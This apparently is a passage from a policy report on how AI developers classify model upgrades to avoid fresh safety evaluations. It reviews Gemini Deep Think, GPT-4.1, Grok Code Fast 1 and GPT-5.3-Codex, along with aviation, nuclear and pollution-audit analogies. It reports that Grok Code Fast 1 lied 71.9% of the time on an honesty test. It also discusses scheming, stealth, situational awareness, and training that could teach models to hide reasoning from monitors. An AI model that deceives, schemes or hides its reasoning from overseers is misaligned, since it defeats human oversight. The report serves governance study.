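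Under the framework then in force, Google DeepMind had to reassess a model if a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it could skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". It could therefore justify relying on old tests by arguing either that the gain was immaterial or that the old assessment still applied. The first argument was difficult to make when a score had more than doubled, and the strength of the second depended on what Google had changed.

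The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said Google had run further evaluations, which showed the model was "safe to launch". Google reportedly still held that its framework did not require them. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, a short document describing a model and its test results.

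Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, contradicts the spokesperson's first answer. It refers to the previous week's Deep Think results and calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". An outside account of the launch, *Gemini Takes the Lead*, also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the basis of Deep Think's recent gains.

Gallagher probably goes too far in inferring that Deep Think was running on "an entirely new model". Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". If both came mainly from the same foundational training run, the company could call them two versions of one model. The spokesperson may have meant this, or may have misunderstood a product that still carried the older name. But even if the two count as one model, the company's rule depended on whether performance had materially increased.

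Comparing Deep Think with plain Gemini 3 Pro mixes the effect of the new model with the effect of the Deep Think setting. Two other scores separate these effects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the new model's score without Deep Think, and *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* gives the score of the November 2025 Deep Think preview, which ran on the old model.

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
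|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Changing the model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 percentage points gained (about 86%) when the two models are compared without Deep Think, and 39.5 points (about 74%) when they are compared with it. The exact share is uncertain because the two versions of Deep Think may have used different amounts of computation. Still, the new model scored far higher without Deep Think than the old model did with it, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from the model, which Google's first answer implied had not changed.

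### What the later tests found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode. The model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which it could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. It also stayed below the alert thresholds that come before those levels for weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, but it passed the one for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

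The new model performed about as well as the old one on tests of stealth and better on tests of situational awareness, both of which bear directly on scheming. It succeeded almost every time on three awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on the other awareness tasks were uneven, so Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reported that the older model solved 3 of 11 awareness tasks and 1 of 4 stealth tasks, but the newer card gives no matching totals.

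Applying the November results to the February model would therefore have underestimated its situational awareness. Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have held, because a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm by scheming, and the evidence on stealth had barely changed. Google's assumption that models built before the next regular test would stay below the critical levels also held.

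Calling the upgrade "new" might not have changed how Google handled the scheming evidence. Google DeepMind's framework at the time treated misalignment as an exploratory topic, outside the four main risk areas the company had to assess, and set no rule for when a misalignment risk was acceptable.

The card does not date the tests, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Google ran before 12 February. The spokesperson's second answer implies that Google ran some before then. If so, Google may have known that the model was acceptable and failed only to publish the evidence. Still, for a week, subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan and selected outside researchers could use the upgrade while the public had only the older model's results. No outside body ruled on whether Google had broken its framework, and Gallagher observes that there is no such body to settle these disputes before a release.

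### An earlier Deep Think that Google treated as new

Google had been more cautious in August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran full evaluations of that release because of its "exceptional differences" from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Google also disclosed training the model with new reinforcement learning techniques. The tests put the model at the early alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google added safeguards while it continued to study the result.

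This is good evidence that a developer can choose the more demanding label without being forced to. It also makes the February 2026 decision harder to explain, though the size of the gain depends on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the 2025 version scored 34.8% against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 13.2 points. The 2026 version scored 48.4% against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of 10.9 points. Google could have called the second gain ordinary on this test, but the gain on ARC-AGI-2 was very large, so a company that chooses its benchmark after seeing the scores can defend either label.

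Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. VentureBeat noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first "point one" update to any Gemini model and interpreted it as a move towards more frequent incremental upgrades. Yet the new model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ARC-AGI-2. Its model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and training data, so outsiders can't tell what change in training produced the improvement.

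### Inference compute

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics of the February release were missing the real problem, which was that Google and other developers had not tested their models at high spending from the start. They should have measured, for example, what a model could do with $1,000 of computation for a single problem. A model's ability increasingly depends on inference compute, the computation it uses while answering, and anyone willing to spend enough could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think did. On this view, Google had not created a new danger by selling extra computation as a product.

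Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against computation and changing safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Such a curve would reduce disputes over classification. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro at up to a hundred times its normal computation, a later product that used fifty times the normal amount would already fall within the tested range.

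Brown made his remarks about Deep Think before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the upgrade looked like the old model with more computation. The scores in the table above count against that explanation. The November preview of Deep Think scored only 14 points higher than plain Gemini 3 Pro, although *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that it spent about 100 times as much. Google DeepMind's hacking tests also count against it. They found that Deep Think performed considerably worse than plain Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the cost of computation, and showed no higher capability even at high spending.

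His general argument still exposes a gap in a trigger based only on training. A developer could give a model far more time to reason without changing its weights, and the model might then pass a stealth test that it had failed on a small budget. The old result would still be accurate for the old budget, but it would no longer support an inability argument. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the growing use of inference compute should itself count as a new paradigm, and that rules based on the amount of training compute may become less useful as a result.

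### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google and OpenAI have also used labels to explain why they published no safety report. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to everyone for free. According to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was forthcoming.

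The label described the product's status but gave outsiders no information about how much its training differed from that of earlier models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed at an international summit the year before. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that PauseAI published the letter. The letter was a form of political pressure, not a legal finding. Google eventually published safety information about the model, including the scheming safety case described earlier, but by then people had used the model for weeks without a report.

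In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a new model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card of its own, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

That word helped determine whether OpenAI's own rules applied automatically. The company revised its *Preparedness Framework* the same week, and the new version automatically covers frontier models planned for external release. For any other model, OpenAI would first have to judge whether it might reach a capability threshold.

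Critics could point to GPT-4.1's performance. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks. A researcher at SplxAI, a security company that tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he saw less difference between frontier and fine-tuned models than OpenAI did. He expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's marketing repeatedly compared it with its popular predecessor.

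OpenAI's label was still defensible, because "frontier" usually means the most capable models available, and GPT-4.1 outperformed only some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests. The company maintained its position and later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. But a model can need new evidence without being the best available. A paradigm-change trigger should compare it with the last model whose evidence the developer wants to reuse. Under that comparison, OpenAI would at least have had to explain a gain of 21 points in coding.

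### A coding model and an honesty limit

xAI's case concerns a commitment. In August 2025 the company published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit, as Gallagher describes it: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company's reply was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

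The argument is somewhat plausible because a coding model may have little occasion to lie to the public, but the exemption covers models in which scheming is a greater concern. Coding models often act as agents that edit files and run commands with little supervision, and a dishonest agent could hide what it had done. Gallagher makes the same objection, arguing that the risk of losing control of a model is greater in such uses.

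xAI later released a general model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the figure is the share of lies. The company therefore appears to have met the limit narrowly for a general model after setting it aside for a coding one. She paraphrases both the rule and the reply, so the dispute may turn on wording that her account leaves out. But if the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI in effect added one only after a model had failed the test.

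### OpenAI's reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the more demanding label, making it its first model classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics accepted the label but disputed what safeguards it required. On Gallagher's reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI announced in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged much later in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

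OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task over a long period without help. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The disagreement later contributed to the allegation under California's law. The attorney general has not announced a decision on that allegation.

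OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Under its interpretation, the safeguards depended on a property it could not reliably measure, so it might never have had to conclude that the condition was met. It could have avoided this by treating the condition as met until it could show otherwise, as it has done as a precaution for some capability thresholds.

A paradigm-change trigger could be gamed in the same way. A developer could truthfully declare a new training method, which would pass an audit of the label, and then argue that the reset covers only evidence from the chain of thought, or only models above some level of autonomy.

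### What would settle each dispute

The disputes depended on quite different facts, and few of those facts concerned how a company had trained its model.

| Model | What the company's position depended on | What could settle the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | The older model's evaluations still applied | Records of which model ran underneath, plus new tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | An "experimental" release did not yet need a model card | A fixed definition of a public release |
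| GPT-4.1 | The model was not "frontier" | A definition naming the models to compare |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | The honesty limit did not cover coding models | The wording of the limit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The safeguards also required long-range autonomy | A binding interpretation, and a way to measure autonomy |

Training records would have settled only the Deep Think dispute. An outsider with full access to the other companies' logs would still have needed to decide what "frontier" meant or whether a limit had an unstated exception. This weakens the argument that developers should decide because they know the most about their training, since outsiders already knew the relevant technical facts in most of these disputes. It also means giving the decision to an auditor would achieve little if the developer could still interpret its own rules.

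Deep Think is also the only case in which a company explicitly applied old evidence to a changed model. It is the closest match to a false "incremental" label, though Google soon pointed to further tests. The record shows that developers choose convenient classifications when their rules allow them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would knowingly misdescribe a major training change.

### Anthropic's open rewrite

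In February 2026, Anthropic instead changed its commitments. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. It also removed the numerical trigger described earlier. The new version added regular public risk reports, outside review of some of them, and roadmaps for future safety work.

Anthropic's staff gave competition as one of the main reasons. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky also cited the pressure on staff to reach convenient findings and the difficulty of preparing safeguards in time.

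In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned, in Gallagher's summary, that investors and suppliers of computing power fund training runs that cost billions of dollars and will not tolerate promises that cut into returns. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also says that, from its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

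Anthropic openly gave up a commitment that would have covered its future models, whatever their training method. Technological change played only an indirect part in that decision. Its speed mattered because safeguards had to keep pace. Neither he nor Kaplan argued that a new training method had made the old promise inapplicable.

This openness made the decision easier to criticise than a quiet reclassification, since anyone could compare the two versions of the policy. But the policy change also had a wider effect than mislabelling one model, because it removed the pause commitment for every later model too. California's requirement to publish and justify material changes makes such a rewrite visible but does not prevent it.

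OpenAI already had a similar exception in its April 2025 framework. Under the clause, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of the companies in these disputes argued that a new training paradigm put a model outside an earlier commitment, perhaps because they could cite competitors' conduct or rewrite their policies instead.

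## Whether outside deciders classify more accurately

Developers have often picked the convenient label when their own rules allowed it. That is a reason to hand the decision to outsiders only if they would get it right more often. No outside body has yet ruled on whether an AI training change was large enough to reset safety evidence. The closest evidence comes from aviation and nuclear regulators, who have long had to decide whether a modified machine is still the one they approved, and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Outsiders have also reviewed one safety case about scheming. Only in the Indian experiment could researchers check the deciders' answers against independent measurements, so the other cases are useful for seeing how outside decisions go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often.

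### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply to amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one. Under the changed product rule, the modified aircraft must in principle meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may keep to older standards if the change is not "significant", for parts the change does not affect, or where the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical to meet. A change counts as significant if, among other things, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. A paradigm-change trigger would need a very similar test.

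Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX was the twelfth model derived from it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the original certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles.

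Boeing employees had discussed what to call the software years earlier. In the notes of a June 2013 meeting, they wrote that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s, and to use the name MCAS only internally. Boeing also had a financial reason to limit training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions before flying the MAX.

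The FAA had the final say, but it relied on authorised representatives, who are Boeing employees with permission to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. One of them agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. These representatives know the design better than most FAA staff, which is why the FAA uses them, but Boeing pays their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

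In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the software kept its earlier label. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An AI developer could make a similar mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. It might classify a small new reward as incremental early in training, then never revisit the decision after its engineers made the reward much larger.

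The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, and they blame "regulatory capture" at the FAA, among other causes. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the committee treats as evidence that the regulations were defective. The meeting notes are strong evidence that Boeing played down how new MCAS was. They are weaker evidence that a fully informed FAA would have classified the change differently, because the employees were worried about extra certification work and training, not about the legal test for a significant change.

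An FAA engineer with an accurate description of MCAS could have worked out what would happen if its sensor failed, so full disclosure might have been enough to correct the label at Boeing. AI is harder in this respect because an evaluator could not tell from an accurate description of a new training method whether the resulting model was more likely to scheme. An outside decider for AI would probably have to run new tests as well.

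### The steam generators at San Onofre

Operators of US nuclear plants classify their own changes under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the design and the methods the operator used to show that it was safe. The current rule, as published in the government's online eCFR, lets an operator make a change without a licence amendment if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of the rule's listed criteria.

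Under several of the eight criteria, an operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents or malfunctions. Another requires approval if the change could create a new type of accident. The eighth concerns evidence rather than hardware. It requires approval if the operator departs from a method of evaluation in the safety report, for example by switching to a different kind of stress calculation, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for the intended application. An equivalent rule for AI might require approval when a developer replaces the assumptions behind its scheming tests, even if the model looks the same.

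The NRC could hardly approve every change in advance. *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reports about 475 quick screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or roughly 49,000 nationwide. Inspectors therefore check a sample. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 10 CFR 50.59 since 1989, while six had obtained a licence amendment first.

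Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger whose thin tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each was 23.6 tons heavier, had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and used redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating.

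Edison planned from the start to avoid prior approval. When it invited bids, it asked for a design that would need no licence amendment and an engineering evaluation to justify that conclusion. The NRC later defended this approach in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (October 2015), because its guidance lets operators redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. That is sensible if the redesign removes the hazard, but an AI developer could likewise avoid a trigger by changing only the features that the trigger's wording mentions.

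An NRC team reviewed the file in 2009 as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. Two of its three members had qualified as inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector who led the review of the generators had joined straight from college and spent two or three days on the file, with help from his colleagues. The team accepted Edison's conclusion that it needed no amendment. The Inspector General later compared the file with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison's screening had not listed.

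On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in one of the new generators leaked and Edison shut the reactor down. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) report in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that the estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. Inspections then revealed unexpected wear in both reactors' generators. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which made them, had miscalculated the flow of steam and water, and tubes had vibrated against one another. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both reactors permanently. It had expected replacing the generators to cost about $680 million.

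### Whether San Onofre had needed approval

Senator Barbara Boxer accused Edison of misleading regulators and the public to avoid a full safety review. In a November 2004 letter, Edison vice-president Dwight Nunn had told Mitsubishi that it would have to "evolve a new design". Boxer argued in a statement published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that Edison therefore knew the San Onofre replacement was not "like-for-like", though it later claimed it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Boxer suggests Edison ‘misled’ public on San Onofre plant* (2013) quotes another part of the letter, in which Nunn noted that large steam generators seemed more prone to wear and called a reliable support design "a paramount concern".

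Edison gave a very different account, according to PBS SoCal's *SoCal Edison Responds to Boxer's Charges on San Onofre*. NRC investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete or inaccurate information. The letter is good evidence that Edison knew the engineering would be difficult, but not that Edison believed it needed approval. "Like-for-like" may have been an honest description of the generators' function, even if it described their design poorly.

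The regulator's officials disagreed about the classification even after the failure. The table gives the views of four of them, as told to the Inspector General.

| NRC official | Did Edison need a licence amendment? | Would a full review have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Former deputy head of the regional office | Yes, in hindsight | Yes; the NRC would not have approved the design |
| Former head of the regional office | Thought major reactor components deserved an amendment | Probably; reviewers would have questioned an unusual design value |
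| Later deputy head of the regional office | No, judging by what inspectors had examined, but they could have missed something | Doubtful |
| Acting director of reactor regulation | Could not say either way | No |

The unusual value was the proportion of steam in the mixture flowing past the tubes. Edison's design allowed 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. A reviewer could have asked why San Onofre was an outlier without finding Mitsubishi's calculation error.

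Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the eighth criterion. Edison had switched stress-analysis programs. Inspectors initially decided that this needed no amendment because engineers had used the new program in "similar" applications elsewhere, although the rule refers to the "intended" application. The inspector who wrote up that finding later conceded that his approach was "probably flawed". But the NRC wrote in its 2015 decision that Edison had shown that the new program was approved for the intended application.

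Another inspector noticed a larger gap in the safety report, which had never described how engineers modelled the flow of steam and water in the original generators. In his view, Edison therefore could not have departed from that method. Mitsubishi's error was in this kind of modelling. AI safety cases could have the same weakness. If a developer relies on reading a model's chain of thought but never writes down that training must not penalise that reasoning, a later penalty would not contradict the safety case, and an outside decider who only compared the documents would find no change.

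The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the NRC in June 2012 to require a licence amendment. More than three years later, the agency ruled that the request was moot because the plant had closed, and that Edison's decision had been consistent with the rule. It treated the Inspector General's findings as shortcomings in documentation and decided that further work to resolve them was not worthwhile. William Dean, who signed the ruling, had co-signed the lessons-learned report with Marc Dapas, who headed the regional office whose 2009 inspection the Inspector General had criticised. Both were independent of Edison, but they were partly judging their own agency's work.

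Dapas and colleagues kept the rule unchanged. They argue that the rule determines only whether the NRC must review a change, and that separate rules require the operator to verify the design. Nobody had recognised the design error when Edison applied the rule, so Edison could not have considered it. This defence is fair, so San Onofre is not a clear case of misclassification. An AI developer could likewise classify a training change correctly and still release a dangerous model, if the danger came from something neither the developer nor the decider had thought to test.

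The case is also a poor guide to how often such rules fail, because it became famous only after a failure. A former head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that a review covering 12 years had found 138 problems with the use of the rule, none particularly significant for safety. Dozens of other plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule without similar trouble. Self-classification with occasional inspection may therefore work well for familiar changes. But a new training paradigm is by definition unfamiliar, and if a model were scheming, nothing like a plant's radiation alarm would reveal that the safety evidence had failed.

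### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to get a yearly pollution audit, and each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of whether a different arrangement would make the audits more accurate. The test was a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that covered 473 plants.

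The researchers put about half the plants, at random, into a reformed system and left the rest in the ordinary one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams repeated a sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technical teams.

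The repeat measurements exposed widespread false reporting in the ordinary system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but the technical teams found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which is suspicious given how much real emissions vary.

Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some of the same audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the effect did not depend on finding more honest people. Average emissions from plants in the reformed system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest reductions.

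This is the best evidence available that outsiders' incentives affect their accuracy. Random assignment rules out that cleaner plants or better auditors happened to end up under the reform. But the experiment tested the whole package, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. A public body that paid AI auditors from a levy but never repeated any of their work to check it might get a much smaller benefit.

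Pollution auditors also have an easier question to answer, because two teams can measure the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit. No instrument can measure whether evidence about scheming still applies after a training change. A second AI auditor could repeat the factual checks, such as looking at whether the reward code penalised the chain of thought or rerunning a monitor on planted misbehaviour. But two honest auditors could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about how much they mattered, as the NRC's officials did.

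A public body could test that judgement indirectly. It might train small models in ways it fully understood, some with a hidden penalty on the chain of thought and some without, and mix the training records into auditors' real cases. These trials would identify auditors who were careless or too eager to please, though passing them would not prove that an auditor could judge a frontier model.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

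*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the one detailed outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. That is about 30 times as much time as the lead inspector spent on San Onofre's steam generators.

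The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked from published documents. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked the logic of each step, looked for ways the model could cause harm that the company had not considered, and wrote rival arguments to test the original.

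The reviewers found several problems that could be spotted without secret information. The case never defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also questioned the premise that a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Harmful changes can get through without anyone hiding them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million.

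These examples weaken the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. They count less against the claim that a scheming model would need to understand its situation, because both incidents were accidents, and a model trying to cause such a failure would have to know where it could make the change. To assess that second claim, the reviewers instead checked the company's citations and concluded that they supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees.

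The reviewers also described how one model could weaken a company's defences in ways a later model might exploit. For example, staff might rely too heavily on an AI system for safety work and stop checking it carefully. The next model could then need less stealth than the original safety case assumed, even if the company trained both models the same way. A decider who looked only at changes in training would miss this change in the company's defences.

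The limits of the review were mostly limits of access. From the published material, the reviewers could not tell:

- whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model, or had meant it only as research;
- whether the "AI model" in the argument included the software, memory, tools and safeguards around it;
- which teams would use the model internally, for what purposes and under what oversight;
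- whether the company had carried out the formal hazard analysis that is normal in other safety-critical industries.

The question about internal use matters because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services used worldwide. A model that helps a few researchers poses a different risk from one that can change the code for Search or Android.

Of the four cases, this review is the closest to judging a training change, because it concerned evidence about scheming in a frontier model. It is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a developer's reasoning. But the reviewers did not have to classify a change, and their accuracy can't be scored because nobody knows whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm by scheming. The review's three-month length would also be a problem in practice. The safety case extended to successor models for four months, so a review that began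 on the first day of that period would have finished with only one month left.

### Payment, records and the burden of proof

In the 737 MAX and San Onofre cases, a public regulator could overrule the company, but its staff knew too little at the time to question the company's description. In Gujarat, private auditors were unreliable under one arrangement and much more accurate under another. An outsider's official title therefore seems to matter less than the conditions under which they work.

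| Case | Who paid the people doing the checking | What they could examine | Who benefited from remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing paid the authorised representatives | The representatives knew the design, but some FAA officials never learned of a major change to it | Boeing, because its description stood unless someone challenged it |
| San Onofre | The NRC | A sample of the operator's file, over a few days | Edison |
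| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant under audit | The plant's emissions | The plant |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | A central fund | The plant's emissions, with some repeat measurements | Repeat measurements left less room for doubt |
| Google DeepMind review | Organisations outside the company | Published documents | Google DeepMind, because the review had no legal force |

The evidence on payment is the strongest because it comes from a randomised experiment, although the reform changed more than payment. It also fits the 737 MAX case, where a Boeing employee who knew enough to question the label agreed to it. But independent pay isn't enough by itself. San Onofre's inspectors worked for the government and had no stake in Edison's profits, yet they missed at least 14 unlisted changes.

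Better access to records would have helped in three of the cases, though in different ways. FAA officials lacked a current description of the software. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case lacked basic facts about how the company used its model. The NRC had a legal right to ask Edison for more information, but gave inexperienced inspectors only a few days to read a very large file. An AI auditor with unlimited access to training logs could fail in the same way without enough time to read them.

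Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as either of these. The NRC's acting director of reactor regulation could not say whether Edison had needed approval, because the records left reasonable questions open. Suppose an auditor were equally unsure whether old evidence about scheming still applied to a newly trained model. In the earlier example, an even chance that the evidence no longer applied put the risk above the developer's limit. If the auditor had to prove that it no longer applied, the developer could rely on it and release the model. If the developer had to prove that it still applied, the evidence would reset and the model would stay unreleased.

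That conclusion about the burden of proof rests mostly on reasoning from one regulator's files, since nobody has tested it by experiment. Making developers prove their case would also be expensive. Edison did need an amendment for a few technical limits affected by the new generators, and the NRC took almost exactly a year, from June 2008 to June 2009, to approve it. At the earlier example's rate of $7.7 million a week, a year's delay would cost an AI developer about $400 million. A decider that demanded proof for every minor adjustment could therefore do a lot of damage, unless it could clear the routine ones quickly.

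## What must be disclosed about training for anyone to judge

Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps only if the decider knows what would count as proof. A scheming model might pass every safety test, so the decider also has to know how the developer trained the model, and developers keep much of that secret.

### Seven facts about training

To judge whether old evidence about scheming still applies, a decider would need at least seven facts:

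- What each stage of training optimised for. Imitating human text and succeeding at tasks may produce different tendencies, so a good record under one objective is a weak guide to the other.
- How much of the training was reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues warn that scaling up rewards for correct outcomes could weaken the incentive to reason in readable language.
- Where the rewards came from. People, automated tests and other AI models make different mistakes when they grade, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes.
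- Whether any reward depended on the chain of thought. If so, the model may have learned to leave out whatever the grader disliked.
- Whether the model can reason at length in internal states. If it can, harmless-looking text is weaker evidence that it has no hidden plan.
- Whether the weights change after release. If they do, test results describe a version that people no longer use.
- Which other models wrote the training data. A model that learns from another model's transcripts may copy how it reasons, including what it leaves unsaid.

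The decider needs these facts about both the new model and the last model cleared on fresh evidence, because the classification depends on the difference between them. Some of these facts would reveal little of commercial value. For example, a developer could state in one line whether any reward depended on the chain of thought, and in what share of training. Architectural details are much more sensitive.

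### What developers already have to report

The EU asks for the most information about training. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep for the AI Office and national authorities. It covers the model's architecture, the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, the origin of the training data and the computation used. The EU code turns this list into a standard form. Authorities can request the completed form but must keep it confidential.

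Under the code, signatories disclose more about models that pose systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones. They send the AI Office a report describing each such model's training method and data, and how these differ from those of their other models on the market. That comparison is close to the information needed to apply a paradigm-change trigger. But a provider could describe its training accurately in general terms without mentioning that some of its reward code could read the chain of thought, and the AI Office wouldn't find out unless it knew to ask.

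The public report required by California's SB 53 covers none of the seven facts. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could start penalising the chain of thought and still publish a complete report without mentioning it.

System cards are voluntary, so companies choose what to include. The table compares the EU's confidential documentation with what some companies have published.

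| Fact | EU documentation | Examples of public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Required | Usually a general description |
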